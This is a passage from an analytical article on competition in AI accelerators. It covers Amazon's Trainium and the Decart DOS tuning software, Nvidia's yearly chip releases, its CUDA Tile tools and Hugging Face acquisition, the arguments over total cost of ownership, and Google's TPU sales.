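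The buyer also has to work out why a job failed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware. Inside AWS, Amazon's staff can read a server's logs and replace the server. An outside buyer has to tell a faulty chip from a loose cable or a compiler error, often without anyone who has seen the problem before. Decart's experience of measuring individual operations would help with a job that runs correctly but slowly, but nothing Decart has published about DOS suggests that DOS can diagnose broken hardware.

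Most buyers run many jobs on one cluster and need software to schedule them. DOS doesn't do this, because it tunes one model at a time. Nvidia has bought two companies that make scheduling software, Run:ai and, in December 2025, SchedMD. SchedMD develops Slurm, the open-source scheduler that many supercomputers use. Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open and neutral between chipmakers, so an outside buyer could end up scheduling work on its Trainium chips with software that Nvidia maintains.

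Updates are harder to manage outside Amazon's cloud than inside it, where AWS can test each new compiler and driver together before customers use them. A new version of Neuron might fix one model and slow down another, so an outside buyer needs versions that Amazon will support for years and a way to check its own models before it updates. Decart could retune models that an update slows down, but it could do this for more than a few buyers only if much of DOS is automatic.

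Buyers will also expect new open models to run on the day of release. Decart's team could help a lot with this, because it is used to fitting unfamiliar models to several chips, and Amazon would have to tune each popular model only once for all its customers. AI-written kernels should speed up the tuning. But tuning that takes "a few weeks" is too slow for release day unless the model's developer shares the design in advance, which Amazon has to arrange. Amazon can have its own open model, Ergo, ready for every buyer.

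Finally, the buyer may have its own model that it wants to run cheaply. Reactor, a startup that builds AI infrastructure, began moving such a model to Trainium in March 2026. According to TechSpot, its engineers had the model running within a couple of months with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents, though the company still does most of its work on Nvidia's hardware. Reactor's co-founder said the software was improving surprisingly fast. TorchNeuron's public release would probably shorten the job today, but an outside buyer may not get help from Amazon employees. DOS would have to do the work they did for Reactor, often for buyers with less expertise than the cloud providers and AI laboratories that Decart used to serve.

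### Whether DOS will stay neutral

Amazon has not publicly promised to keep DOS working on other makers' chips, but it has good reason to keep it working on Nvidia's. AWS has announced plans for at least 3 million more Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2028. If DOS made all of them 5% more productive, Amazon would gain the equivalent of 150,000 GPUs. At $53,000 each, those would be worth about $8 billion, more than Amazon is reportedly paying for Decart.

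Amazon would capture only part of that, directly through the GPUs it uses for its own services and indirectly if customers chose AWS because DOS was available there. It would gain nothing from making GPUs more productive at Microsoft or Google. Amazon will most likely keep DOS working on Nvidia's chips, but only for itself and its customers, and drop the TPU version.

Most companies that buy Trainium for use outside Amazon's cloud will already own Nvidia GPUs and would like one tool for both. With a neutral DOS, a buyer could compare the two chips on its own models and move back to Nvidia if it was unhappy with Trainium. That would make Trainium less risky to try, so Amazon might win more first orders, but it would also make it easier for those buyers to leave. A supplier with a small market share usually gains from this trade-off, and Amazon has few outside customers to lose.

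To support Nvidia's new chips, Amazon's engineers will need early access to them. Nvidia normally gives large cloud companies such access, but it may share fewer technical details now that the engineers work for the designer of a competing chip. A version of DOS for Nvidia's newest GPUs in 2027 would be better evidence of Amazon's neutrality than any statement from the company.

### Nvidia's new programming tools

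Nvidia has been making its chips easier to program. In December 2025 it released CUDA Tile, which lets developers write kernels in Python as operations on tiles, much as Triton does. The compiler chooses the special instructions for the matrix units. Those instructions changed with each of Nvidia's last two major designs.

The compiler first turns the tile program into an intermediate code called Tile IR. Like PTX, this code isn't specific to one GPU, so the programmer shouldn't need to rewrite the kernel for each generation. Nvidia has also written a version of Triton that produces Tile IR, so Triton's users can benefit without learning another language. Nvidia has brought its CUTLASS library to Python for experts who want more control.

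These tools make CUDA easier to write, which weakens one of the main reasons to look for an alternative. They may also help Nvidia's rivals, because a tile program leaves out most of the GPU-specific details about threads, and Trainium works on tiles too. An AI model converting a kernel to NKI has less to undo if the original uses CUDA Tile rather than older CUDA code. The NKI version would still have to specify where the data goes and which engine does what.

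### A new chip every year

Nvidia now releases a new data-center design every year, up from about every two years. It followed Blackwell with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, and plans to release Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027. The first outside buyers of Trainium will therefore compare it with Rubin Ultra, and Trainium3 already did worse than Rubin in tests by Chen and colleagues.

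By Nvidia's figures, Rubin's memory runs at about 22 terabytes a second, and the chip does 35 to 50 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, depending on the task. Amazon's targets for Trainium4 are about 24 terabytes a second and 25 petaflops. Trainium4 should match Rubin's memory speed about a year later but do arithmetic more slowly, so Amazon will have to compete mainly on price. Nvidia's pace also forces its customers to retune their kernels every year, and DOS is meant to speed up that work.

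In December 2025 Nvidia also agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a maker of chips that keep their data in SRAM, and to hire its founder. Like Groq's chips, Amazon's Trainium3SR uses SRAM to answer individual users quickly, so Nvidia will compete with that system as well.

### Investments and Hugging Face

Nvidia has invested heavily in its customers. In November 2025 it promised Anthropic up to $10 billion, and the two companies agreed to tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips for Claude. In early 2026 it invested $30 billion in OpenAI. These investments haven't tied either company to one supplier. Amazon has also invested in both, and Anthropic has arranged for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Amazon (2026). In return for their money, Nvidia and Amazon seem to get large orders and close work with each laboratory's engineers.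 A startup that depends on one investor for both cash and chips has less freedom to spread its orders among suppliers.

Nvidia's most important recent purchase is probably Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million shared models. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced the $12.93 billion agreement on 3 September, after press reports of talks in August. *Nvidia nears $12.9 billion deal to buy open-source AI platform, Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes the deal as a way for Nvidia to strengthen its grip on open-source AI.

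Rival chipmakers depend on Hugging Face because many developers use its libraries to load and run open models. Amazon built TorchNeuron to work with those libraries, and Google tested TorchTPU on the site's most popular models. Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support many kinds of accelerator and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported that concern about Hugging Face's neutrality was growing even before the agreement.

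Nvidia could hardly lock rivals out of the existing libraries, because they are open source and anyone can continue developing them separately. But it could less visibly favor its own chips by spending more on support for them, so that new models arrive with fast Nvidia kernels and rivals have to catch up. Nvidia has at least made a public promise that people can check, which Amazon hasn't done for DOS.

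### The argument about total cost

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that buyers should look at the total cost of running a data center instead of the price of a chip. In 2024 he said that competitors' chips wouldn't be cheap enough even if they were free.

Huang's own figures can be used to test this. In 2025 he estimated that a data center with 1 gigawatt of power costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. If the total is $55 billion, the building and everything else cost $20 billion, which is what a competitor's data center would cost with free chips. Nvidia's would then have to produce 2.75 times as much from the same power to be the better buy. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $600 million a year to each, which changes little. Nvidia could have that large an advantage over a rival with very poor software.

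It is much less plausible for Trainium3. If a gigawatt of Trainium cost half as much as a gigawatt of Nvidia's equipment, the data center would cost $37.5 billion, and Trainium would need only 68% of the output of Nvidia's chips to match their output per dollar. Huang's general point is still right, because a 50% discount on the chips cuts the cost of the data center by only 32%, and weak software can easily reduce output by that much.

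On a podcast in April 2026, Huang said that nobody had shown him a lower total cost than Nvidia's, and complained that neither Trainium nor TPUs had appeared in SemiAnalysis's public tests. Seven months later, Chen and colleagues published results in which both matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost. Annapurna's engineers helped validate SemiAnalysis's detailed measurements of Trainium, which is common for such tests but means they weren't fully independent. The published costs are also for owning the chips and exclude the profit that an outside buyer will pay Amazon.

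Nvidia can also cut its prices. Xie and colleagues think Amazon has a huge opportunity because rival chipmakers charge such large markups. But Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a $53,000 chip costs it roughly $13,000 to make, and it could halve the price and still earn a gross margin of about 50%. It has no need to do so while customers buy every chip it can make. If supply catches up with demand after 2027, price cuts may erase the savings that Amazon's outside customers planned on.

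### Amazon's own orders from Nvidia

In March 2026 AWS said it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, beginning that year. In August it added 2 million for 2027 and 2028, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*. *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가…엔비디아 "내년 더 성장"* (권, 2026) reports that the new order consists of Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips. Even at the estimated price of a GB200, 2 million chips would cost more than $100 billion.

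Jassy said on the October earnings call that AWS installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year. If the 2 million new GPUs arrive evenly over two years and the rate stays the same, they will make up about 44% of the accelerators AWS installs. Their share of the added computing power will be larger, because each is faster than a Trainium3. The actual share will depend on how quickly AWS grows and when the rest of the first million arrive.

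Amazon made this commitment about a month before it apparently began serious negotiations with Decart, so it may order fewer GPUs later if DOS makes Trainium more attractive. But it evidently expects customers to want Nvidia's chips until at least 2028.

### Google's head start

Google has already tried selling its chips outside its own cloud, as Amazon plans to do. Jassy said only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip good enough to sell, and the other is clearly Google. IT之家 reported in June that Google was already delivering its hardware to customers. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and has them made, revealed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks. Around the same time, reports that Meta would use Google's chips in data centers caused "tremors in the industry", according to Taipei Times (2025).

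These orders show that a rival chip can win very large customers from Nvidia, and that those customers will buy the hardware as well as rent it. Both customers were unusually well prepared, since Anthropic had used TPUs in Google's cloud for years, and Meta designs its own accelerators and helped Google write TorchTPU. Anthropic also placed its orders about a year before TorchTPU came out, so better PyTorch support can't have persuaded it.

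Google's experience is therefore encouraging for Amazon's sales to companies like Anthropic, which hardly need DOS. It is too early to tell whether companies with no kernel engineers will also buy TPUs for their own data centers, because TorchTPU has been public only since October 2026. If they start doing so in 2027, Amazon will have much better evidence that software had held them back.
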